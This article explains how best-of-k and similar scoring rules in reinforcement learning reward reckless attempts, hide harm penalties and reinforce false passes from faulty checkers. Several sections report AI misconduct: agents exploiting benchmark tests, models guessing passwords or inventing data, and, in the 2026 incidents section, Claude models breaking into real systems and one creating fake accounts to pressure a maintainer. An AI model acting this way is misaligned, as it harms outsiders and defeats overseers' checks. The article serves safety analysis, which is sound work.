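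| Gambling squares on the route | Average total | Best possible total | Chance of the best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.75 | 3.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 25% |
| 3 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 12.5% |

Each gamble lowers the average total by 0.25 and raises the best possible total by 0.5. The agent was trained to maximize the average of the top fraction τ of totals (a different τ from the one above), which is the strong form of drop-worst. At τ = 0.1 or less, the trained agent took the route with three gambles and reached the top total, about 4.5, in roughly one episode in eight. At τ = 0.25, it no longer took that route. This matches the table, since the top quarter of totals averages 4 with two gambles and 3.75 with three.

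The agent chose the route with the lowest average because that route was best under its objective. More experience would only make its estimate of the odds more precise. It won nothing in about 3% of episodes, rather than the 12.5% expected from following the whole route. When the first gamble failed, the top total was out of reach, so every remaining move looked equally worthless to the agent. It then moved at random, which often led it onto squares that pay 1 for certain.

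### Copying lucky episodes

An agent can learn to gamble even when nobody chose a risk-seeking objective. Some methods train a network on recorded episodes to predict the next action from the situation and the episode's final score. A developer then enters a high score as the input, and the agent takes the actions the network predicts. This resembles discarding the low-scoring episodes and imitating the rest.

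Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this fails. In their smallest example, one action always pays 1. Another also pays 1 half the time, but it loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5. A third is also a losing gamble. The recorded episodes contain all three actions equally often. Among the episodes that scored exactly 1, two thirds used the sure action and one third used the second one. An agent that copies this mixture averages

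$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

although it asked for a score of 1 and could have had it every time. More recordings would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

Repeating the procedure on the agent's own episodes would help in this case. The gamble's share would fall from a third to a fifth and then to a ninth, because the sure action reaches 1 twice as often as the gamble does. But if the developer asked for a score that only a gamble can reach, the selected episodes would contain only gambles.

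Paster and colleagues address this by averaging scores before selecting. Their method, ESPER, sorts episodes into groups that reflect what the agent did but contain no information about how the environment's chance events turned out. It trains one network to predict the next situation and another to form groups that don't help with that prediction. Each episode is then labeled with its group's average score, so a lucky gamble gets the same label as an unlucky one. In the small example, ESPER scored 1.0, while the best result from ordinary imitation was −0.02.

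The gap also appeared in a simplified version of 2048, a sliding-number puzzle that adds new tiles at random. ESPER won about 81% of games, and ordinary imitation won 57%. Training on all five million recorded steps instead of 5% of them did not improve ordinary imitation, but it moved ESPER's results closer to the requested score. But ESPER needs a good model of how the environment behaves, and its results can vary with how the groups happen to form.

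### Forgiving the agent's own later mistakes

Agents often score low for reasons other than luck or a bad choice of action. For example, an agent may make an excellent first move and then waste it through clumsiness that training will remove. *Biased Estimates of Advantages over Path Ensembles* (Lei, Li and Lin, 2019) used a maximum to avoid penalizing the first move for such mistakes.

To judge an action, a program can add up the rewards over the next k steps and let a critic predict the rest. A larger k includes more of what the agent did later. Standard methods average the estimates for different values of k. Lei and colleagues took the highest, so their maximum is over several estimates from one episode rather than over separate attempts.

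In their worked example, a first move leads to a position where one choice gains 2 and the other loses 2. An untrained agent chooses at random, so the first move averages 0, the same as its alternative. When an episode ends with the loss, the short estimate for the first move is 0 and the long one is −2, so the maximum is 0. When it ends with the gain, the maximum is 2. Using the maximum, the first move averages 1 and ranks above the alternative. This ranking is correct because the agent can learn to make the right second choice.

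If a coin toss decided between the gain and the loss, the calculation would again give 1, but no amount of training could teach the agent to avoid the loss. Lei and colleagues give a similar example, in which taking the maximum gives the wrong action a score of 1 and the right one 0.5. They therefore use the biased estimate only some of the time (with a probability of 0.3 to 0.5 in the experiments below) and train the critic without it.

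Taking the maximum worked well where rewards were rare. In a maze built in the video game Doom, where the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal in time, the success rate approached 100%, compared with an average reward of 0.6 for the original method. On a version of HalfCheetah with sparse rewards, the final reward was 40% higher. Taking the minimum did worse than the original method on both tasks and on a simpler maze.

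Two walking tasks gave the opposite result. A simulated two-legged figure had to walk on flat and sloping ground, where one wrong movement could lead to a fall several steps later. The figure failed to learn to walk with ordinary PPO or with PPO using the maximum, and with the maximum it fell almost at once. It learned to walk with the minimum, which counts later trouble against the actions that came before it.

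Optimism and pessimism don't account for all of the results. On each of five standard control tasks, using the estimate furthest from zero, whether positive or negative, beat ordinary PPO, while using the maximum or minimum helped on only some. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a stronger learning signal.

### Finding a route first and making it reliable later

Another way to use a maximum safely is to follow it with a second stage that has to cope with chance. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, did this with Go-Explore, a method for games where rewards are rare. Its first stage works as follows:

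1. Group similar game screens into cells, and store the best route found so far to each cell.
2. Pick a promising cell and restore the game to that exact state.
3. Take random actions from there.
4. Store any new cells, and replace an old route when the new one scores higher or is shorter.

This stage is extremely optimistic because it keeps one successful route and discards every failure. The route is a fixed list of button presses, which works only if the game responds the same way each time. The second stage trains a policy to match or beat these routes while its actions are randomly disturbed. A route that depends on exact timing then loses its advantage, because the policy must score well on average.

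The table shows five of the eleven games that went through both stages:

| Game | Best routes, first stage | Trained policy, with disturbances | Best earlier method | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 24,758 | 43,791 | 11,618 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 60,529 | 95,756 | 26,364 | 69,571 |
| Pitfall | 6,945 | 6,954 | 0 | 6,463 |
| Gravitar | 13,385 | 7,588 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
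| Venture | 3,074 | 2,281 | 1,916 | 1,187 |

Scores rose in seven of the eleven games, stayed level in one and fell in three. Scores can rise because the second stage fine-tunes the play and can combine routes from ten separate searches. The Gravitar score fell by more than 40%, perhaps because that part of the first-stage score depended on the game being predictable, though training could also have fallen short for other reasons.

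The correction can fail, and it takes a lot of computation. An earlier paper on the method, *Go-Explore* (2019), reports that the second stage failed on Montezuma's Revenge with one demonstration and succeeded with ten. The second stage also took more computation than the search. The search had exploited a bug in the game that inflates the score, so the researchers had to filter out the routes that used it by hand before training on the rest.

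Go-Explore also worked for a simulated robot arm that was rewarded only when it put an object on a particular shelf. Ordinary PPO never received a reward in a billion steps of training. Go-Explore's search found varied solutions, including some that threw the object onto the shelf, and the trained policies succeeded in 99% of trials. All of this took place in simulators, where the program can restore any earlier state and failed attempts do no damage.

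### Forgiving partners who are still learning

In a team, an agent's score also depends on what its partners do. When several agents learn at once, each one's best policy keeps changing because the others' policies change, which *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls the moving target problem. A good action may score badly only because a partner hasn't yet learned its part.

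Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2018), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with the Climb Game. Two agents choose an action at the same time and both receive the same reward. The last two columns show how the first agent would rate its own actions while its partner still chooses at random:

| First agent's action | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C | Average | Highest |
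|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 | 11 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 | 5 |

Agents that learn from average rewards begin with C. Each then finds that B gives a slightly higher reward, and they both settle on B for a reward of 7. They can't reach the reward of 11 for both playing A, because whoever switches first loses 30. Agents that judge each action by its highest reward go straight to A.

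Using the maximum fails once rewards depend on luck. In a second version of the game, playing B together gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but the highest reward for B is 14, so these agents prefer B to the certain 11.

A permanent bias toward good results has the same weakness. Hysteretic learning, a common method for teams of agents, lowers its estimates more slowly than it raises them. If it lowers them at a quarter of the speed, its estimate for the 14-or-0 gamble settles around 11.2, just above the value of the better choice.

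Lenient learning makes the forgiveness temporary. As *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it, the agent keeps a temperature T for each action in each situation. When a result would lower its estimate, the agent ignores that result with probability

$$1 - e^{-KT}$$

where K is a constant. Each update multiplies the temperature by a number slightly below 1. If KT starts at 2 and this number is 0.99, the agent at first ignores 86% of disappointing results. After 100 updates it ignores 52% and after 500 only about 1%, so its estimate approaches the ordinary average. By then, ideally, the partner has learned to cooperate, and any bad results that remain are due to luck and should count.

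The switch from leniency to averaging is hard to time. Palmer and colleagues built a longer version of the Climb Game, in which two firefighters must each make an irreversible choice before tackling a fire together. Lenient and hysteretic learners mostly did well when they could see each other choose, but neither method reliably found the best joint plan when they couldn't. Agents that stayed lenient for long were misled by lucky rewards, while those that turned to averages too early avoided the best plan because of failures to coordinate.

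Palmer and colleagues therefore separated low scores caused by clashes from those caused by bad luck. For each type of plan, their method estimates the range of total rewards that occur when the agents coordinate, discards episodes outside that range, and learns from the rest. In the game with the gamble, such a filter would remove the −30 from a clash but keep both the 14 and the 0, so B would be worth 7 and A would be worth 11. The method consistently found the best joint plan in both layouts, with and without random rewards. This works because a clash lowers the score far more than bad luck does. If the two produced similar scores, the range would not separate them.

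## When does a forgiving score reward reckless attempts?

Go-Explore and the firefighting agents could ignore their failures because everything happened in a simulator. Outside a simulator, an agent scored on its best attempt still loses almost no score when another attempt causes a disaster, and a larger penalty hardly helps if it is part of the episode score. Counting harm separately fixes this, provided someone can measure the harm. If harm isn't counted separately, scoring by the maximum is safe only if developers can undo failed attempts or keep them from taking effect, and if a reliable checker picks the best attempt.

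### How a maximum erases a penalty

Suppose an attempt scores +1 with probability 0.3, 0 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.1, where −10 represents a disaster such as deleting a customer database. The average score is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, so an agent judged by its average would do better to stay idle. If the agent instead makes eight attempts and keeps the best score, at least one attempt succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7^8, or 0.94. The expected best score is also 0.94, because the best score is negative only if all eight attempts end in disaster, a one-in-a-hundred-million chance. The chance of at least one disaster among the eight is 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%.

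Raising the penalty from 10 to a million lowers the best-of-eight score by only 0.01. That score counts only the best attempt, so it leaves out any damage from the other seven, even though the damage from all eight adds up.

A careful agent that succeeds with probability 0.2 and never does damage makes the problem plain:

| Eight attempts | Reckless agent | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | −0.70 | 0.20 |
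| Mean after dropping the lowest score | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Best score | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Chance of at least one disaster | 57% | 0% |

The reckless agent scores higher than the careful one under best-of-eight. If a single score is dropped instead, the careful agent is still ahead, but the reckless agent's average is no longer negative.

The training signal also loses the distinction between harmless failures and disasters. In a group of 16 attempts with five successes, nine harmless failures and two disasters, the mean gives each success an advantage of 1.94, each harmless failure 0.94 and each disaster −9.06. With k = 8, the version of best-of-k that Walder and Karkhanis used in training gives each success 0.05 and every other attempt exactly 0, so the update does not steer the agent away from disasters.

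A penalty does count when it falls on the attempt that would otherwise have been the best. If an attempt solves the task and also wipes the database, it scores −9, and another attempt sets the maximum. But the agent loses at most the one point it would have gained, whether the penalty is 2 points or 2 million.

### Counting harm outside the maximum

The simplest repair splits each attempt's score into a benefit B and a harm H, takes the maximum over the benefits only, and subtracts the total harm afterwards:

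$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(B_1,\dots,B_k)\right]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[H_1+\dots+H_k\right]$$

λ sets how heavily harm counts against the score. With λ = 1, the reckless agent scores 0.94 − 8 = −7.06 and the careful one stays at 0.83. To outscore the careful one at the same success rate, the reckless agent would have to cause a disaster in fewer than about one attempt in 700. In training, each attempt is now penalized for its own damage, so a disaster in the group of 16 gets −10 instead of 0.

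The harms need summing, not averaging, if all eight attempts really take place. Averaging them would give the reckless agent −0.06 and charge one eighth of the true damage. Stopping early is a cheap improvement. If the agent quits at its first success, its best score is unchanged, but the chance of a disaster falls from 57% to 25%. (It has to know at once that it has succeeded.)

Zhao and colleagues likewise suppress bad outputs through a separate term with its own weight, but the rest of their objective uses the mean, so their experiments don't test how such a term works with a maximum.

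When there is no agreed way to weigh a harm against benefits, a designer can set a limit on the harm and maximise the best benefit within it. The limit for each attempt has to tighten as the number of attempts grows. To keep the chance of any disaster at 1%, each attempt can carry a chance of about one in 800 if there are eight attempts, or about one in 10,000 if there are a hundred. Research on constrained reinforcement learning usually limits the expected harm per episode, which is again an average, so a limit of 0.1 would permit a 10-point disaster in one attempt out of every hundred.

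An agent also has to estimate how harmful an untried action is. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) combines optimism about reward with pessimism about harm. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent acting step by step.) Before each episode, the method does the following:

1. From past episodes, estimate how the environment responds, what each action earns and what harm it does.
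2. Where evidence is thin, shift the reward estimate up, and shift the harm estimate up as well.
3. Among the policies whose inflated harm stays within the limit, choose the one with the highest inflated reward.
4. Until such a policy is sure to exist, repeat one that the designers already know to be safe.

Optimism keeps the agent curious about rewards, while actions of unknown harm stay off limits until there is evidence that they are safe.

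Such evidence takes many attempts to gather when the harm is rare. After n harmless attempts in a row, an observer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only harm rates above roughly 3/n. Showing that an attempt meets the limit of one in 800 would therefore take about 2,400 harmless attempts. Running that many is easy in a simulator but usually impractical on a live system, which may be why designers are tempted to be optimistic about safety too.

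*Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) analyses the temptation to make reckless attempts for an agent that must learn the safety limit from experience. Optimism there means adopting the most lenient limit that the evidence allows. The paper's theorem bounds total violations by a quantity that grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. If violations grew that fast, going from 100 episodes to 10,000 would cut the average violation per episode to a tenth, but the total would rise tenfold. Because the damage keeps accumulating, the bound may be acceptable for overspent budgets but is a poor guarantee against deleted databases.

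Both papers maximise average reward. They support treating harm separately, but don't establish how well a harm limit works alongside a best-of-k benefit.

### When nobody can undo an attempt

The formula for best-of-k assumes that every attempt starts afresh. A disaster that can't be undone breaks this assumption, since it may also end the series. The table gives the chance of at least one success for the two agents above:

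| Attempts allowed | Reckless, with resets | Reckless, disaster ends the series | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

Without resets, the reckless agent can never score above 0.75, because a quarter of its series end in disaster before the first success. The careful agent overtakes it at six attempts. So when disasters are permanent, allowing more attempts makes caution more attractive, even to someone who cares only about getting one success, but an agent trained with resets would never learn this.

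Several methods are meant to teach agents which steps are irreversible. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) describes an earlier approach by Eysenbach and colleagues, who trained a second policy to return the environment to its starting state. If that policy is predicted to fail from some position, the step that led there was probably irreversible.

In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a person resets the environment on request and marks where the agent's last stretch of behaviour became irreversible. Because the agent can't leave an irreversible state by itself, a binary search can find the turning point, with about ten questions for a thousand steps. Each step in such a state earns slightly less than the lowest ordinary reward, so the agent learns to rate actions that lead there below all others. This works for an agent that maximises average reward. Under best-of-k, the penalty would again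 mostly lose its effect, because it is part of the episode score and only the highest score counts.

*Learning to Undo* (2025) gives the agent an undo operation and an estimate of how reversible each action is. In two test environments, this cut catastrophic failures and illegal actions by more than 99%, and total reward was 55–66% higher than with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action. Most of the improvement came from the undo operation. One part of the reversibility estimate hurt performance when the agent used it without undo. These results are highly relevant to simulators and databases with backups, but only slightly relevant to an agent that sends payments or emails.

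Rewarding reversibility has another weakness, which *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) illustrates with an omelette. Breaking the eggs is irreversible, and so is setting the kitchen on fire. A reward for being able to return to the starting state is lost equally in both cases, so once the agent has to break the eggs, the reward gives it no reason to avoid the fire. The paper instead proposes rewarding the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, so a fire loses more reward than breaking eggs because it rules out far more tasks.

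### Drafts and live attempts

Some attempts have no effect until somebody accepts them. Suppose a coding agent writes eight patches in isolated copies of a program, and an engineer installs the best one. A rejected patch that would have wiped the database never touches the real data. The maximum score is the right measure here, and it would be a mistake to penalize the agent for damage that never happened. The agent can take risks freely as long as the isolation holds and the tests reveal which patch is safe.

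When an agent makes eight attempts to repair a live server, they all act on the same server, and choosing the best one afterwards doesn't undo the others. A reset may not undo all the damage either. If the agent broke into a stranger's computer from a test machine, the developer can restore the test machine but not the stranger's computer. Outsiders bear the damage from every attempt, while the person who chose the scoring rule gets the best result and may never hear about the others.

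An agent may also get fewer attempts in deployment than it was scored on in training. In the first example, an agent chosen for its best-of-eight score of 0.94 gets −0.7 on average if it runs once. Running it eight times doesn't help if nobody can tell which run succeeded, because a run picked at random has the same average. If the attempts are live, the damage from the other seven adds to the loss.

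### More attempts find more false passes

Choosing the best attempt requires a checker, and checkers make mistakes. A false pass is a wrong attempt that the checker accepts. If attempts are correct with probability α, and the checker accepts a fraction ε of the wrong ones, then the share of passes that are false is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}$$

On any one task, an accepted answer is as likely to be correct on the hundredth attempt as on the first. But across tasks of different difficulty, more attempts can raise the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose the checker accepts 2% of wrong answers, and the agent is right half the time on an easy task and 1% of the time on a hard one. Then 2% of accepted answers are wrong on the easy task and 66% on the hard task. With one attempt at each, the hard task rarely produces an accepted answer, so only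 5.5% of all accepted answers are wrong. With up to 100 attempts at each, stopping at the first acceptance, nearly every task produces an accepted answer, and 33% of them are wrong. The share rises because most of the extra attempts go to the hard task, where accepted answers are least reliable.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured this on mathematics problems. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before one passed the checker, then had human experts and two language models judge a sample of the passing answers:

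| Judge | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12% | 18% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7% | 10% | 13% |

Human reviewers judged half of the answers that took five to eight attempts to be false passes. The language models caught at most half of these false passes, so adding another model as a second checker would still have let many through.

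In the same paper, Rao and colleagues compared models trained on pairs of passing and failing answers. A Llama model trained on pairs picked from 16 attempts averaged 20.7% on five mathematics tests. With pairs picked from two attempts, it averaged 21.7% on a third as many pairs, so making eight times as many attempts did not raise the average. The gap is small, and Rao and colleagues offer a second explanation for it: learning from very rare answers forces a larger change in the model.

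In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models write programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then checked that program against a much larger hidden set. A correct program earned 1, a program that passed the basic tests but failed the hidden ones (a false pass) lost between 0 and 8, and finding no passing program earned 0. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten. When the penalty for a false pass exceeded the reward for a correct program, the best number for a weak model could be zero.

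In the two-task example, each attempt at the hard task yields a correct pass 1% of the time and a false pass about 2% of the time. If a false pass does as much harm as a correct pass does good, each attempt is a net loss on average, and retrying makes the agent more likely to hand over something wrong.

Checkers that give graded scores have a similar weakness. In *Best-of-Majority*, Di, Ji and colleagues (2026) analyse a procedure that generates N answers and submits the k that score highest under an imperfect scoring model. In the worst case, its shortfall against the best answer grows at least as fast as √(Nε²/k), where ε² is the scoring model's average squared error, until the shortfall reaches a constant. Generating more answers makes it more likely that the scoring model will badly overrate one of them. To reduce this risk, they consider only answers that appear often among the N, which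 removes rare mistakes that score well but not mistakes that the generating model makes often.

Agents with access to a computer can pass falsely in ways that a model answering mathematics questions can't. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing runs for exploits of the test. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, they found exploits on 24% of the tasks that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 passed and 73% of the same tasks for the later Claude Fable 5. Often the agent had found the reference solution in the project's version history. For the newest models in the audit, the figures dropped to 11% (Fable 5.1) and 0% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra).

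These numbers don't isolate the effect of repeated attempts, and the test conditions differed between models. But a task counted as exploited if any passing attempt at it used an exploit, so this counting rule is a maximum too, and more attempts can only raise the count. After closing a loophole, Luo and colleagues ran new attempts to see whether agents could reach the same information another way, and in some cases the agents could. Running many attempts is a good way to find flaws in a checker, if someone reads the transcripts before rewarding the attempts.

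### False passes as training rewards

When a false pass earns reward, training makes it more common. But a loophole matters only if the agent happens to find it, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of checker errors in training. In one experiment, the word "python" triggered a false pass, and the model's true success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", the rate levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because it earned too little reward. Making more attempts raises the chance of finding rare triggers. If one attempt in a thousand hits a loophole, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of including a hit, while a batch of 512, the number that TTT-Discover makes at every step, has a 40% chance.

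Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied which false passes training reinforces most. In one of their environments, a model solving programming problems could define its own test function, which the checker then ran. They show that under group relative policy optimisation, a false pass gets its largest advantage when few other attempts in its group pass. The table adds the credit under pass@8, using the training formula of Walder and Karkhanis:

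| Passes in a group of 16 | Advantage of each, ordinary training | Credit of each, pass@8 training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.001 |

In ordinary training, a lone false pass gets about four times the weight of a false pass among eight passes. Under pass@8, it gets about 800 times the weight. Groups with a single pass are mostly hard problems, where false passes are most common, so pass@k training gives the most weight to passes where the checker is least reliable. Li and colleagues didn't train with pass@k, so the last column isn't a measured effect, but based on the arithmetic, I expect faulty checkers to do more damage under pass@k than in ordinary training.

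Li and colleagues also tested penalties, using a stronger and more expensive checker to audit about a third of the passes. Scoring a caught false pass like an ordinary failure only removes the reward for it. If all the passes in a group are false, every score is then equal and the agent learns nothing from that group. Scoring a caught false pass at −2.5, as far below a failure (0.5) as a pass (3.5) is above one, trains the agent to avoid false passes. With that penalty, and with the groups with the fewest passes audited first, false passes fell from about a quarter of all attempts to nearly none within about ten training steps. With the same penalty but groups audited in random order, they were still at 36–52% late in training.

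Taking the maximum would undo this repair. Suppose four of 16 attempts are caught false passes that score −2.5, and the other twelve are ordinary failures that score 0.5. Any set of eight contains at least four ordinary failures, so its best score is 0.5, and all 16 attempts get zero weight. The penalty for cheating then has no effect, so like the penalty for the deleted database, it has to be applied outside the maximum.

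### Guessing pays even with one attempt

Scoring can reward recklessness even with a single attempt (k = 1) and a plain mean. Many tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this kind of grading helps explain why language models state falsehoods confidently.

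The scoring scale causes reckless attempts, and changing it can prevent them. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining earns zero, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). With c = 3, the agent should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

Best-of-k also weakens this remedy, because it can reward guessing even when the scale penalizes wrong answers. Suppose an agent is 20% sure of each of several independent guesses, and c = 3. A single guess has an expected score of 0.2 − 2.4 = −2.2, so the agent should abstain. But seven guesses and one abstention have an expected best score of 0.79, because the abstention guarantees at least 0 and wrong answers can't lower the maximum.

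### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents took harmful actions against real outsiders during security tests, raising the question of whether their training scores had rewarded recklessness. That September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems. Each model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a test network. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

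Anthropic found that the models were reckless, as they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm, and that their reasoning was biased, as they explained away evidence that their targets were real. It found no single root cause, but it suspects flawed training tasks that rewarded exploiting loopholes. In some computer-use tasks, the intended solution was unavailable, and models guessed passwords or invented data instead.

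The evidence for a training cause is mixed. Early in the training of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in 3.4% of episodes. Late in training, they appeared in 2.0%. If the reward had been steadily reinforcing biased reasoning, the share should have risen. But Anthropic had also removed some training tasks that were designed to be impossible and that rewarded only stopping, partly out of concern that they made the model lazy. It now calls this a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, a version trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

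Those tasks resemble tests that give credit for "I don't know". When an impossible task is graded pass-or-fail, stopping earns 0 and a reckless attempt earns 0, or 1 if it fools the checker, so the attempt never scores worse than stopping. If the agent is rewarded for stopping, a reckless attempt can score worse, even at k = 1 and with the same aggregation rule.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident from July. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine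 of 43 runs. At that rate, eight independent runs would include at least one with such actions about 85% of the time, but a best-of-eight score would not show them.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although in a separate conversation it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. An explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. The researchers hypothesise that training favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the model finish its task. They call their evidence indirect because they had no access to details of the training.

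Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's simulations. They also suspected more often that they were in a test of their behaviour, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

Neither investigation identifies the aggregation rule used in training, and readers can't infer it from the behaviour. An agent could learn to continue a task regardless of damage under a best-of-k objective, or under ordinary training on the mean if the checker rewarded finishing the task and the score left out the damage. To tell these explanations apart, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models under each rule and compare how often they cause harm.

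## What do best-of-k and all-of-k test scores say about an agent?

A test score rarely shows which rule developers used to train an agent, but it can help someone decide whether to use the agent if it measures what that use requires. An agent that succeeds in 70% of its attempts at a task has a pass@8 above 0.999 and a pass^8 of about 0.06. The first figure is relevant to a user who can retry and recognise a success, and the second to one who needs the agent to do the same task eight times with nobody checking. On recent workplace tasks, the gap between the two kinds of score is wide even for the best agents. When testers look for a dangerous ability or a harmful act, the cautious figure to report is the chance that it occurs at least once in k attempts.

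### Matching the score to the use

Pass@k suits someone who can run k attempts and has a sound checker to pick out a success. A programmer with thorough tests meets both conditions, because a failed patch wastes only computing time. Without a checker, pass@1 is the relevant score, however many attempts the agent makes. Pass^k suits work that the agent repeats unattended, where one failure among many successes still reaches a customer.

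Pass@k also leaves out the cost of retries. An agent that stops at its first success, with a limit of eight attempts, makes about 1.4 attempts on average if its success rate is 0.7. At a success rate of 0.1, it makes 5.7 and still fails 43% of the time. Whatever the limit, the average cost per success on a single task is the price of one attempt divided by the success rate. A model that costs twice as much per attempt therefore has to succeed twice as often to match the cheaper model's cost per success.

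### τ-bench and uneven difficulty

When Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024, their best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. Current models are far stronger, but in later tests agents still score much lower on pass^k than on a single attempt.

If every task had a success rate of 61%, pass^8 would be 0.61^8, or about 2%. The measured figure was roughly twelve times higher because some tasks were much easier than others. For example, an agent that always solves a quarter of the tasks and solves the rest 48% of the time has an average success rate of 61% and a pass^8 of 25%. If p is the success rate on a task, p^k curves upward as p increases, so the average of p^k over tasks is never lower than the k-th power of the average success rate.

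Pass^8 is roughly the share of request types that the agent handles dependably, and as k grows, pass^k approaches the share that the agent never gets wrong. The agent has only a 2% chance of correctly handling eight randomly drawn requests in a row, so even pass^k can overstate how reliable an agent is when it works unattended.

Repeated testing was fairly expensive at the time. Yao and colleagues paid about $0.61 per attempt for the agent and the simulated customer together, so eight attempts at each of the 115 shop tasks would have cost about $560.

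### Repairing software

The largest set of repeated attempts comes from Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests. They combined three models with two scaffolds (a scaffold is the program that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results) and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times. The table shows two of the twelve combinations, in percent, along with what the scores would be if every task were equally hard:

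| Agent | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview with R2E-Gym | 15.5 | 34.4 | 52.9 |
| The same, if all tasks were equally hard | 0.5 | 34.4 | 87.9 |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 49.1 | 63.5 | 76.2 |
| The same, if all tasks were equally hard | 10.3 | 63.5 | 99.4 |

When tasks vary in difficulty, an agent's best-of-k and all-of-k scores are both closer to pass@1 than they would be if it had the same success rate on every task. Computing them from the average success rate therefore overstates the benefit of retries and understates consistency.

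The largest rise from pass@1 to pass@5 is 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 with R2E-Gym. The paper's summary describes this as the largest gap between the best and worst case, but the full distance from pass^5 to pass@5 is larger, at 37.4 points for the first agent in the table and 27.1 for the second.

The randomness is hard to remove. Even at a temperature of 0, where a model should choose the same words every time, small numerical differences in the computation remain, and results varied between runs at least as much as before. In one pair of attempts at temperature 0, a model wrote identical reasoning for 93 tokens (words or parts of words). In one attempt it then searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and broke the program, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the problem. Lowering the temperature can also reduce success. DeepSWE-Preview with nano-agent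 solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero.

### A day at the office

The more recent *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a simulated working day in one of 60 occupations. A single language model plays all the colleagues and judges whether the agent did everything it should and nothing it shouldn't. The 100 tasks are technically easy, and the difficulty is in knowing what to share, whom to ask and what to leave to others.

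The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort, passed 68.2% of tasks on a single run. On the 94 tasks with three graded runs, it passed 84.0% at least once and 50.0% every time (95% interval for the latter: 40% to 60%). So it failed at least once on about 40% of the tasks it had passed at least once.

In one task, the agent is a television programming director who has to move a local show. An advertiser needs a new slot, but the sales manager must approve the slot before the agent offers it. The agent did everything correctly in one run and offered the slot without approval in the other two. Pass@3 counts this task as solved. The agent passed 32 tasks on some runs and failed them on others, and in 16 of these, a failed run included something the agent was not supposed to do.

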